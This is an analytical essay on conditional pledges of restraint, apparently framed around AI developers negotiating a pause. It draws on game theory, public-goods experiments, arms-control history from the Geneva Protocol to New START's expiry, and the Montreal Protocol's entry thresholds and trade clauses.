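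The folk theorem in game theory says that players who meet repeatedly can sustain a wide range of outcomes by threatening to retaliate. Kalai and colleagues prove, as their main result, that two players who meet only once can achieve the same range by making binding conditional promises. Any average payoffs that the game allows can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Nobody has to make a promise, since each player can still play the original game. The result also holds for more than two players if those who punish a defector can coordinate.

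Some of these outcomes depend on chance. In one of the paper's games, two players get 2 each if both fight and 0 each if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. They can average 5 each only by drawing lots over who gives way. They can do this without a neutral party by each sealing the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. One player gives way if the numbers match, and the other does if they differ. A player who picks at random keeps the odds even whatever the other picks.

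The theorem shows that joint restraint can be an equilibrium, but joint racing remains one too. Kalai and colleagues say that the players need a high degree of coordination to settle on the same equilibrium, and suggest that ordinary conversation beforehand would often be enough. They describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life.

Computer programs come closest to such a counterpart. In the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's model of program equilibrium (2004), which Kalai and colleagues describe, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A program might cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two players who submit this program will cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else. However, two programs written for the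 same purpose but worded differently would defect against each other. Programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code may never finish. Tennenholtz's players also randomise separately, so they sometimes both fight or both give way. In a version of the fighting game, the best equal result they can reach is 3⅛ each, compared with 5 each for players who draw lots together.

### Conditional pledges in the laboratory

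Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested whether people can use such pledges. His 195 subjects, mostly students, played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a project, and each contribution gave every group member 6 points. In about half of the groups, players chose directly whether to contribute. In the others, each player stated the minimum number of other contributors they required, from zero to four, or refused to contribute. A computer then selected the largest set of contributors whose conditions were all met. For example, if three players each required two other contributors, a fourth required four, and the fifth refused, only the first three contributed.

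The table gives contribution rates over the last ten rounds. In the second row, each player had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and knew only whether they themselves would benefit. The rates in that row count only players who benefited.

| | Simple choice | Conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Some players may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

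Contributions began at similar levels under both methods. They then declined under simple choice but rose under conditional pledges in the groups where everyone knew that all five benefited. In the last four rounds, each of those groups had four or five contributors. One player could still stay out, earning 34 points while the four contributors earned 24 each.

Reischmann explains that a pledge can be free of risk. Suppose three players are contributing and two are refusing, so that the refusers earn 28 points each. Either refuser can safely switch to "only if all four others contribute", which changes nothing by itself. When the second refuser does the same, all five contribute and everyone earns 30. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, prove that if players keep moving to pledges that are risk-free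 and no worse than their current ones, a group can settle only on an outcome where nobody could earn more without someone else earning less. In the 2015 data, 14 of the 20 groups using conditional pledges settled, all of them on such outcomes. But only about half of the pledges met both conditions, so the theory predicts the groups' final outcomes better than it describes the pledges that led to them.

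When players did not know who benefited, the conditional groups collapsed in the final rounds, more sharply than the groups with simple choice. Some players tried to free-ride on a settled group, and the other players' contributions then stopped too, under the conditions they had set. This is the drawback of a pledge that responds to defection, and it is worse when several pledges depend on the same few contributors.

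*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment that allowed contributions of different sizes. Each player could make two offers of the form "x units if the total reaches y", using one to protect the current position and the other to propose something better. When players knew one another's benefits, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than when players simply chose how much to contribute. When they did not know one another's benefits, simple choice did equally well. That is discouraging for technology rivals, who seldom know what restraint is worth to each other.

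A computer applied every pledge in these experiments, so no player could break one. Each round put 10 points at stake, worth 25 euro cents, and a group that failed could try again a minute later, whereas firms negotiating a pause may get one or two attempts. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) studies pledges without a central authority and finds conditions under which one-sided pledges lead to efficient contributions, but it still assumes that the pledges are binding. Oechssler calls the paper very preliminary.

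### How such a pledge fails

The promiser's strongest temptation is to race once the others have held back. Suppose the four firms' payoffs build up month by month, and the three honest firms resume racing as soon as they notice a cheat. The cheat earns 6 a month until then and 0 afterwards, while joint restraint earns each firm 3 a month. Cheating therefore earns more than restraint if it goes unnoticed for more than half of the remaining time. In a six-month pause, a firm that cheats at the start must go unnoticed for more than three months to gain, but one that cheats with a month left needs only about two weeks. A firm can make its promise believable near the end only if breaking it would lose the firm something else, such as a deposit or a contract with a customer who cares about the pledge.

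If nobody can observe whether the condition has been met, a rival can win real restraint by falsely claiming to have met it. An honest promiser that foresees this will want proof it cannot get, so its pledge never takes effect. Promises that respond to other promises have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether a commitment that the other side cannot see changes anything.

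Some conditions can be observed but will never be met. C's pledge is an example, because C demands 6 months from B and B has offered at most 3. A company that promises to stop once every other developer in the world has stopped will probably never have to, but it can still take credit for the offer.

A vague pledge lets the firm that made it decide whether its condition has been met. "We will slow down if others take comparable steps" commits a firm to nothing until someone defines "comparable", and the firm will probably write that definition itself. In their example of competing shops, Kalai and colleagues require each advertisement to determine one selling price for every advertisement the competitor could print, and they say the newspaper should reject any that does not.

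### A test for an empty pledge

AI Lab Watch, a website that keeps a list of AI companies' safety commitments, recommends conditional pledges for steps that would help if every leading developer took them but would be costly and ineffective for one alone. It adds that a company should explain how it could get assurance that the others will act. A reader can test any such pledge by imagining that the other parties meet its condition tomorrow, and then asking:

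- Which parties have to act, and does each of them have the power and some reason to do it?
- What evidence would show that they had acted, and who would judge it?
- Could two outsiders work out from the text alone what the promiser must then do, from what date and for how long?
- Would the promiser have done it anyway? After the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, according to Cramton and colleagues, China pledged emissions equal to what forecasters already considered business as usual.
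- What would the promiser lose by not doing it, and is that more than it would gain?

"We will slow down if others take comparable steps" fails on every question except perhaps the fourth. A stronger version might read: "We will not release a new model for six months from the day B and C publish this same pledge and admit the inspector we have all named. If we break this pledge, we will forfeit our deposit." Its strength still depends on the size of the deposit and the skill of the inspector, but readers can check both.

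A sincere pledge can fail the test. C may want 6 months from each rival before it gives up 3 of its own. Its pledge has no effect while B offers 3 months, but it would bind C as soon as B offered 6, so the test needs repeating whenever a rival changes its terms.

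## Reciprocal arms restraint without a treaty

Governments have made conditional pledges about weapons for a century, usually without a deposit to forfeit or an inspector to judge whether the condition holds. Some turned a treaty into such a pledge by attaching conditions when they joined. The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban developing, making or stockpiling them. Separate conventions later banned these activities for biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). The Protocol has no verification mechanism, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats.

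The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and Britain in 1930, each with two reservations, according to ProCon. The Protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and it would stop binding them towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies broke it. When the United States ratified in 1975, it reserved a right to retaliate in kind that covered only chemical weapons. So many states made reservations that the Protocol effectively became a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first. According to NTI, many governments have since withdrawn their reservations.

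### Gas in the Second World War

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and France declared that they would observe the Protocol, and Germany gave a matching assurance. All three had gas or were preparing to make it. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which would have been a first use. Germany later produced thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies knew almost nothing about. The United States was not yet a party to the Protocol, but in 1943 President Roosevelt promised that it would use gas only if its enemies did so first. That December, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas bombs, which the Americans had sent in case they needed to retaliate.

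Despite these stocks, no army made large-scale use of gas on a European battlefield. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would use gas against military targets across Germany if Germany used it against Soviet troops, and Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. Moral revulsion can hardly explain Germany's restraint, since its government murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers. Italy and Japan did use gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol, and Japan used it in China.

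Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why Britain and Germany refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War, because the same fear did not protect cities or merchant ships. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares gas with bombing and submarine warfare and attributes the difference in restraint to the habits and doctrines of the armed forces. The German army relied on rapid advance, which contaminated ground would have slowed, and British bomber commanders preferred explosives and incendiaries. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) gives more weight to the stigma that decades of prohibition had attached to gas.

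These explanations are hard to separate. In 1944, for example, Churchill asked his military planners to consider using gas against Germany. They advised against it, partly because they doubted that it would be decisive and partly because they expected gas attacks on British cities in return. The legal condition seems to have mattered less than either concern. Japan was Germany's ally, so on a literal reading of Britain's reservation, Japan's use of gas in China had already released Britain from its promise not to use gas against Germany, but Britain still held back.

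### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Western powers went ahead with the tests they were about to begin. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open, provided that the Soviet Union also stopped, and Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the meantime, arguing that the Western tests had released it, and set off two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that these explosions freed the United States from its offer but that it would still refrain from testing.

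The three powers then went nearly three years without a test, although their promises grew looser. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to announce it first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the French tests among its reasons. It started two days later and exploded more than 40 devices in just over two months, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States tested a small device underground on 15 September but did not return to atmospheric testing until April 1962.

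The Soviet Union gained this lead by preparing in secret. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the largest bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev told weapons scientists in July 1961 to get ready for tests that autumn. This was a breakout, in which one party leaves an agreement to gain a lead before the others can respond. Either side could detect a large explosion within hours, but neither could see preparations inside the other's laboratories. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

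### Small steps, announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin restraint between rivals who see every offer as a trick. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small concessions and carries out each on schedule, even if the rival does not respond at first. It chooses steps that the rival can easily check and invites a response without dictating its form. If the rival reciprocates, the initiator takes larger steps. If the rival exploits a step, the initiator retaliates just enough to cancel the gain. The initiator keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step puts its survival at risk.

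Under GRIT, one side accepts small losses to learn about its rival's intentions. In the four-firm prisoner's dilemma, a firm loses 3 if it holds back alone for one month and 18 if it does so for six. It may learn as much about its rivals from the first month as from the other five. But the evidence helps only if some rival would respond, and in a true prisoner's dilemma, a rival responds only if it expects its response to affect the next step.

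Kennedy came close to following this advice in June 1963, when he announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

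The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a partial test of Osgood's theory in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He found that each side answered the other's gestures and that tension fell, until the process slowed in the autumn. The sequence fits the theory, but it's a single case, and the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had given both governments a strong reason to improve relations. The main concession also gave up little, because both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground. Each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

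### A moratorium that the United States did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium required a greater sacrifice. He announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. President Reagan refused. His administration argued that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests beforehand, that the United States could not verify a ban, and that it needed tests to modernise its arsenal.

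Gorbachev extended the halt several times even though the United States had not met his condition. In 1986 he allowed a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the argument about verification. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium. In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. That test was on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February.

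Gorbachev's offer was public, easy to check and repeated for 18 months, so it met most of Osgood's requirements. It failed because the Reagan administration preferred that both sides keep testing rather than both stop, so, as in the Deadlock game described earlier, a conditional promise gave it nothing it wanted. Governments changed their minds when the Cold War ended. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, and the United States stopped in September 1992, after Congress voted for a moratorium.

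### Warheads withdrawn by announcement

The largest reductions came from pledges made in a series of speeches. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017), Bush promised to bring home and destroy all ground-launched short-range weapons deployed overseas, and to stop carrying tactical weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances.

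Bush did not make his withdrawals depend on a Soviet response, but he hoped for one, and it came eight days later. Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval tactical weapons into central storage. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992. The next day Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, promised to halve the stockpile of tactical weapons for aircraft. He offered to take the other half out of service only if the United States reciprocated.

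By the mid-1990s the United States had fewer than 1,000 tactical warheads, compared with nearly 5,000 deployed overseas alone in 1991. Its total nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. Koch writes in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute that no other period in American nuclear history saw so large a reduction in so short a time. The stockpile includes long-range weapons, so the initiatives on tactical weapons account for only part of the fall.

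Russia's cuts are much less certain. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 warheads, a gap about twice the number that the United States had overseas. In 2007 a Russian general said that his country had cut these weapons by half in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defence troops and 30 percent on submarines. Outsiders cannot convert those percentages into warhead numbers without an agreed starting figure. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also criticizes the two sides for declaring proportions without ever agreeing on data. The State Department questioned Russia's record in 2005 but did not repeat the concern in its 2017 compliance report.

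Some of the restraint has since ended. In 2005 Russia said it kept all its tactical nuclear weapons in central storage on its own territory, but in 2023 President Vladimir Putin said Russia had deployed some in Belarus. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a storage site there appears to be nearing completion.

### Keeping the New START limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The two governments had already been relying on each other's word since 2023. Russia suspended its participation that year and the United States stopped applying the verification provisions a few months later, but both said they would respect the limits.

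On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. He called them "voluntary self-limitations" and said that Russia would later decide whether to extend them (Moscow Times, 2025). RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quoted him as requiring that the United States do the same and avoid steps that would upset the existing balance of deterrence. An outsider can partly check the first condition, but Putin would decide what counted as upsetting the balance. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that some Russian officials have suggested that new American missile defences might affect Russia's willingness to keep the limits.

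Putin did not offer to resume inspections. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, a commentary from Stanford University's CISAC, explains that satellites can check the limits of 700 and 800 with fairly high confidence, but that counting the warheads on each missile is much harder. The US government had already concluded that Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024. CISAC still thought the offer was worth trying for a year because the balance would not deteriorate much and the United States could add warheads later if needed.

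The United States hesitated mainly because China was expanding its arsenal and would not join the talks. A limit agreed with Russia would therefore also restrain the United States against China, which was under no limit. President Trump did not accept the offer. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Six days later, Russian officials said Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did.

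Russia's pledge therefore depends on American conduct, though the United States has promised nothing in return. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quoted a source who said that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. The United States says any real agreement must include China, which declines to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

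### Testing on an "equal basis"

The informal halt to nuclear testing is also under strain. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would make the halt permanent, has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did. In autumn 2025 Trump claimed that Russia and China were testing in secret. He also said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis", RFE/RL reported. Putin told his military to prepare options for resuming tests, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States went first, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. China said it would keep its moratorium and denied having a secret testing programme.

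In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said "equal basis" meant responding to a standard that China or Russia had already set, SpaceWar reported. He said the United States did not intend to return to huge atmospheric explosions. It was ready to conduct small tests to match the ones it alleged, he said, according to the Express Tribune's *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026). In August he was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). In November Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency said that ruling out a return to testing would be too optimistic, and that Russia would respond proportionately if anyone tested.

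All three governments now describe their policy as a response to the others. This arrangement is stable as long as each believes the others are holding back. But the American accusation concerns explosions small enough to be hard to detect. Washington proposes to respond with its own tests, and Russia has promised to respond to those. Even a false accusation could therefore end the halt in testing.

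### Costly promises and cheap ones

| Case | How quickly a party could reverse | Whether rivals could see a breach | What the parties gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1939–45 | Days or weeks, from existing stocks | Yes | A weapon whose value many commanders doubted |
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Days after the announcement, with secret preparation | Yes, for large explosions | New weapon designs |
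| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Months | Yes | Little, since tests could move underground |
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | Weeks | Yes, for all but small explosions | 18 months of Soviet tests |
| Tactical warheads, 1991–92 | Years for destroyed warheads, less for stored ones | Hardly | Mostly weapons the Cold War's end had made less useful |
| New START limits, from 2026 | Days for bombers, months for submarines, years for some missiles | Launchers yes, warheads hardly | For the United States, more warheads to set against China's |

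Being able to see violations was not enough to sustain these pledges. Everyone could see the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, but by then the Soviet Union had its lead, and a country that responds with its own test only starts to catch up. The threat of prompt retaliation seems to have done more to prevent the use of gas, because an attacker could expect a reply in kind within days, long before gas could win the war.

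Some of the cuts of the early 1990s lasted longer than others because they were harder to reverse. The United States would have to rebuild the artillery shells it destroyed, but Russia only had to move stored weapons to put them in Belarus. Promises to share information are even easier to drop. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing military data under the Vienna Document, a voluntary European arrangement (War on the Rocks, 2026).

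A state outside the arrangement can also weaken it, as France did in 1960 and China does now. Kennedy's 1963 pledge allowed for this by applying only as long as other states also refrained from atmospheric tests. Eisenhower's offer in 1958 and Putin's in 2025 named only the main rival, so neither covered what would happen if a third country did not show restraint.

States choose which weapons to make promises about, so the successes probably exaggerate the effect of promises. Suppose holding back costs one of the four firms 1 instead of 5. It gains 2 from its own restraint, so it would hold back even if all its rivals raced. It will therefore keep a published pledge to hold back "if you do", and an observer may credit the condition with restraint that would have happened anyway.

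States were similarly selective in the terms they offered. The Soviet Union proposed halts to nuclear testing in 1958 and 1985, each time just after completing tests of its own. Bush withdrew nuclear artillery shells that had lost much of their purpose when Germany reunified, but he kept nuclear bombs in Europe, which Russia has since repeatedly asked the United States to remove. Putin's 2025 offer covered only the forces that New START had limited, so it left out Russia's tactical weapons and its nuclear-powered cruise missile.

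The better evidence comes from cases in which a government wanted the weapon and still held back. Churchill was interested in using gas in 1944, but his planners worried about retaliation. That worry, along with doubts about gas itself, probably helped restrain Britain. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 lasted 34 months, even though laboratories on both sides wanted to test.

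## Treaty clauses for joining and leaving

A government that publishes a pledge may hold back and find that few others have done so, or it may still be bound after a rival has broken away. Treaty drafters address the first risk with clauses on when a treaty takes effect and how its members treat outsiders, and the second with clauses that let a member exceed a limit or withdraw. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how the joining clauses can work, and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show how much the leaving clauses can achieve.

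### Joining the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful sunlight. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so each country would gain from the others' cuts whether or not it made any itself. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2011), the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, while the Europeans wanted only a freeze. In September 1987 governments settled on a 50 percent cut from 1986 levels, to take effect in 1998.

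The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) set limits that would bind no state until at least eleven had ratified, and those states had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The attached list of ratifications shows why both tests mattered. The count passed eleven on 17 October 1988, when Luxembourg and Portugal ratified. By then the United States and Japan had joined, along with Uganda and New Zealand, but Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had not.

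Seven members of the European Community, including Britain, West Germany and Italy, ratified together on 16 December, and France followed twelve days later. When the Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, its members accounted for more than four-fifths of world consumption.

Other clauses removed reasons to wait or to bargain for special terms. A country that joined late had to meet immediately every limit that already applied to the original members, so it could not gain extra years of production by delaying. No country could attach reservations like those that had turned the Geneva Protocol into a promise not to use gas first. Members could also tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, if that majority represented at least half of all members' consumption, and the tighter cuts bound even those who had voted against them. According to a United Nations handbook, the cuts agreed in Copenhagen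 took effect for all members in this way in September 1993.

### What it cost to stay outside

Members also had to restrict trade with non-members. They had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect, and a ban on importing products containing the chemicals would follow a few years later. From 1993, members could no longer subtract CFC exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption, so those exports used up part of their domestic allowance. A country that refused to sign could still escape the import bans by showing that it kept to the same limits. The OECD described this use of trade restrictions as novel.

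The bans changed what a country gained by staying out. Suppose the four firms from the earlier examples are countries facing the prisoner's dilemma, and each treaty member restricts trade with each outsider. Each restriction lowers the outsider's payoff by 2 and the member's by 0.5.

| How many of the other three join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | −4.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
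| Payoff from staying out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the trade restrictions, a country that stays out while the other three join gets 6. With them, it loses 2 for each member that stops trading with it and gets 0, whereas joining would give it 3. A country now does better by joining if at least two others join, so the dilemma has become an assurance game. An entry threshold of three protects a country from joining alone, which would leave it very badly off. If two others have signed, a third gains 0.5 by making the treaty take effect, and a fourth gains 3 by joining the other three.

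Scott Barrett's explanation of why the Montreal Protocol worked centers on its restrictions on trade with non-members. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he describes a tipping point beyond which each country wants to join because enough others have. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he adds that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. He also notes that the Protocol limited consumption as well as production, so a member could not meet its target by closing its factories and importing the chemicals instead.

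DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had its own reasons to want its rivals restricted too. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard, which left DuPont to judge the evidence. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes, which would cost customers several times as much as CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 while European manufacturers kept supplying CFCs for theirs, so American companies had already faced restrictions that their rivals had not.

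In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. Sunstein attributes the change in the industry's position to progress on safe substitutes, and Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements. Limits on everyone would create customers for these more expensive substitutes. In March 1988, nine days after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

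### Bringing in the developing countries

Because the consumption threshold was based on 1986 levels, when China and India used few CFCs, the Protocol could take effect without them. But their demand for refrigerators was growing and could eventually have undone other countries' cuts. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could therefore delay its cuts by ten years. It could not withdraw until it had been subject to the cuts for four years, which, on a plain reading, kept it from using the grace period and then leaving.

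Delay was not enough for China and India, which also wanted help with the cost of switching. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover that cost. They promised 160 million dollars over the first three years and up to 80 million more if other countries joined, a condition aimed mainly at China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007, according to Barrett, the rich countries had paid in 2.27 billion dollars.

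*Who will win the ozone game?* argues that poor countries did not exploit their strong bargaining position, and that the grace period made the agreement unstable. A country with ten years before its first cut could build an industry that it would later be reluctant to close. Its eventual limit also depended on its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, if that was below 0.3 kilograms per person, so using more CFCs in those years could raise its limit.

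Richer producers may already have done the same. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) finds evidence that countries changed their output before the negotiations to secure a better starting point, and that the net effect was to raise world production. Its model has only two players, the United States and the rest of the world, so it cannot identify which other countries were responsible. Still, any pact that bases limits on past activity rewards parties that increase their activity before signing.

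### Did the trade clause do the work?

In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) modelled ratification of the Montreal Protocol as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Wagner used the ratification dates to estimate whether one country's decision sped up or delayed the others'. If countries had mainly wanted to free-ride, each ratification would have made the others more willing to wait. According to the survey *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa 2022), Wagner found that ratifications instead reinforced one another, shortening the average time to ratification by 12 percent, or 208 days. This implies that countries would otherwise have taken about four years and nine months on average.

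Trade ties were the strongest of the three factors behind this effect, ahead of reputation and fairness. Bellelli and colleagues also cite Neumayer's study of six treaties, which found that a country's imports and exports helped predict ratification only for the three that restricted trade, including the Montreal Protocol. A Routledge report (1996) on the Protocol's trade provisions concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) associates freer trade with faster ratification of the Protocol's later amendments.

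This evidence does not show that the clause was decisive. Wagner's figure measures how much sooner countries ratified, and a gain of seven months would not have determined whether the treaty succeeded. The figure also depends on the model's account of how governments choose, since nobody can observe a Montreal Protocol without a trade clause. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, apply a similar approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Their simulations illustrate how full participation can come sooner when ratifications reinforce one another, but they also rely on a model for the comparison that cannot be observed.

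Sunstein offers a simpler explanation: restraint was cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to the United States at 21 billion dollars and the benefit at 3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancers. Had the United States acted alone, the benefit would still have been 1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, so it faced no dilemma. Sunstein concedes that the agency may have had an interest in a favourable result, but argues that the government's beliefs mattered more than the exact numbers. Another study that Bellelli and colleagues cite also found only weak incentives to free-ride on the Protocol.

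This explains American enthusiasm better than it explains worldwide membership. Britain worried about the effect on its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, and poor countries expected to pay for substitutes they had not invented. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics to the members, joined in 1992, and writers on the Protocol often cite it as a country persuaded by the trade clause. The trade restrictions and the fund reached China and India at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from their decisions which mattered more. The treaty also helped make substitutes cheap, since DuPont needed to know that customers would have to buy them. Barrett, who gives the clause more credit, agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favourable and says that saving the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

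### What a threshold should count

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would make permanent the halt in testing described in the previous section, opened for signature in September 1996. It will take effect 180 days after all 44 states named in the treaty have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear powers wanted this rule because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

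India objected to being named and blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 1998 India and Pakistan both tested. Thirty years after the treaty opened, nine of the 44 remain outside:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
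- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Getting all 44 required ratifications would probably have been hard even without these disputes. If each state had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about one in ten. The list also gave a veto to countries that nobody feared would test, such as Colombia, which had one small research reactor and did not ratify until 2008.

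| Treaty | What had to happen before it took effect | Time from signing or opening |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ratification by the US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Under two years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ratification by 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Ratification by 55 parties, including rich and ex-communist countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Seven years |
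| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Not yet in force |

A threshold works best when it counts the parties whose absence would make the others' restraint worthless or too burdensome. It is usually better to measure these parties' combined weight than to list them by name, because others can then take a holdout's place. Under the Montreal Protocol, only a country or bloc with more than a third of consumption could block the treaty alone. A pact to limit a technology could similarly base its threshold on the signers' share of production capacity instead of the number of companies.

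A threshold based on weight alone can still give one party a veto. After the United States, which had produced about 36 percent of the relevant emissions in 1990, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had produced about 17 percent. Russia already had a generous emissions allowance and took until late 2004 to ratify. Barrett writes that Canada and Japan also obtained easier rules on counting the carbon absorbed by forests and land in exchange for joining. Negotiators who set a high threshold by weight should therefore expect to make concessions to whichever party turns out to be pivotal. The measure of weight should also include parties likely to matter later, as China and India did for CFCs.

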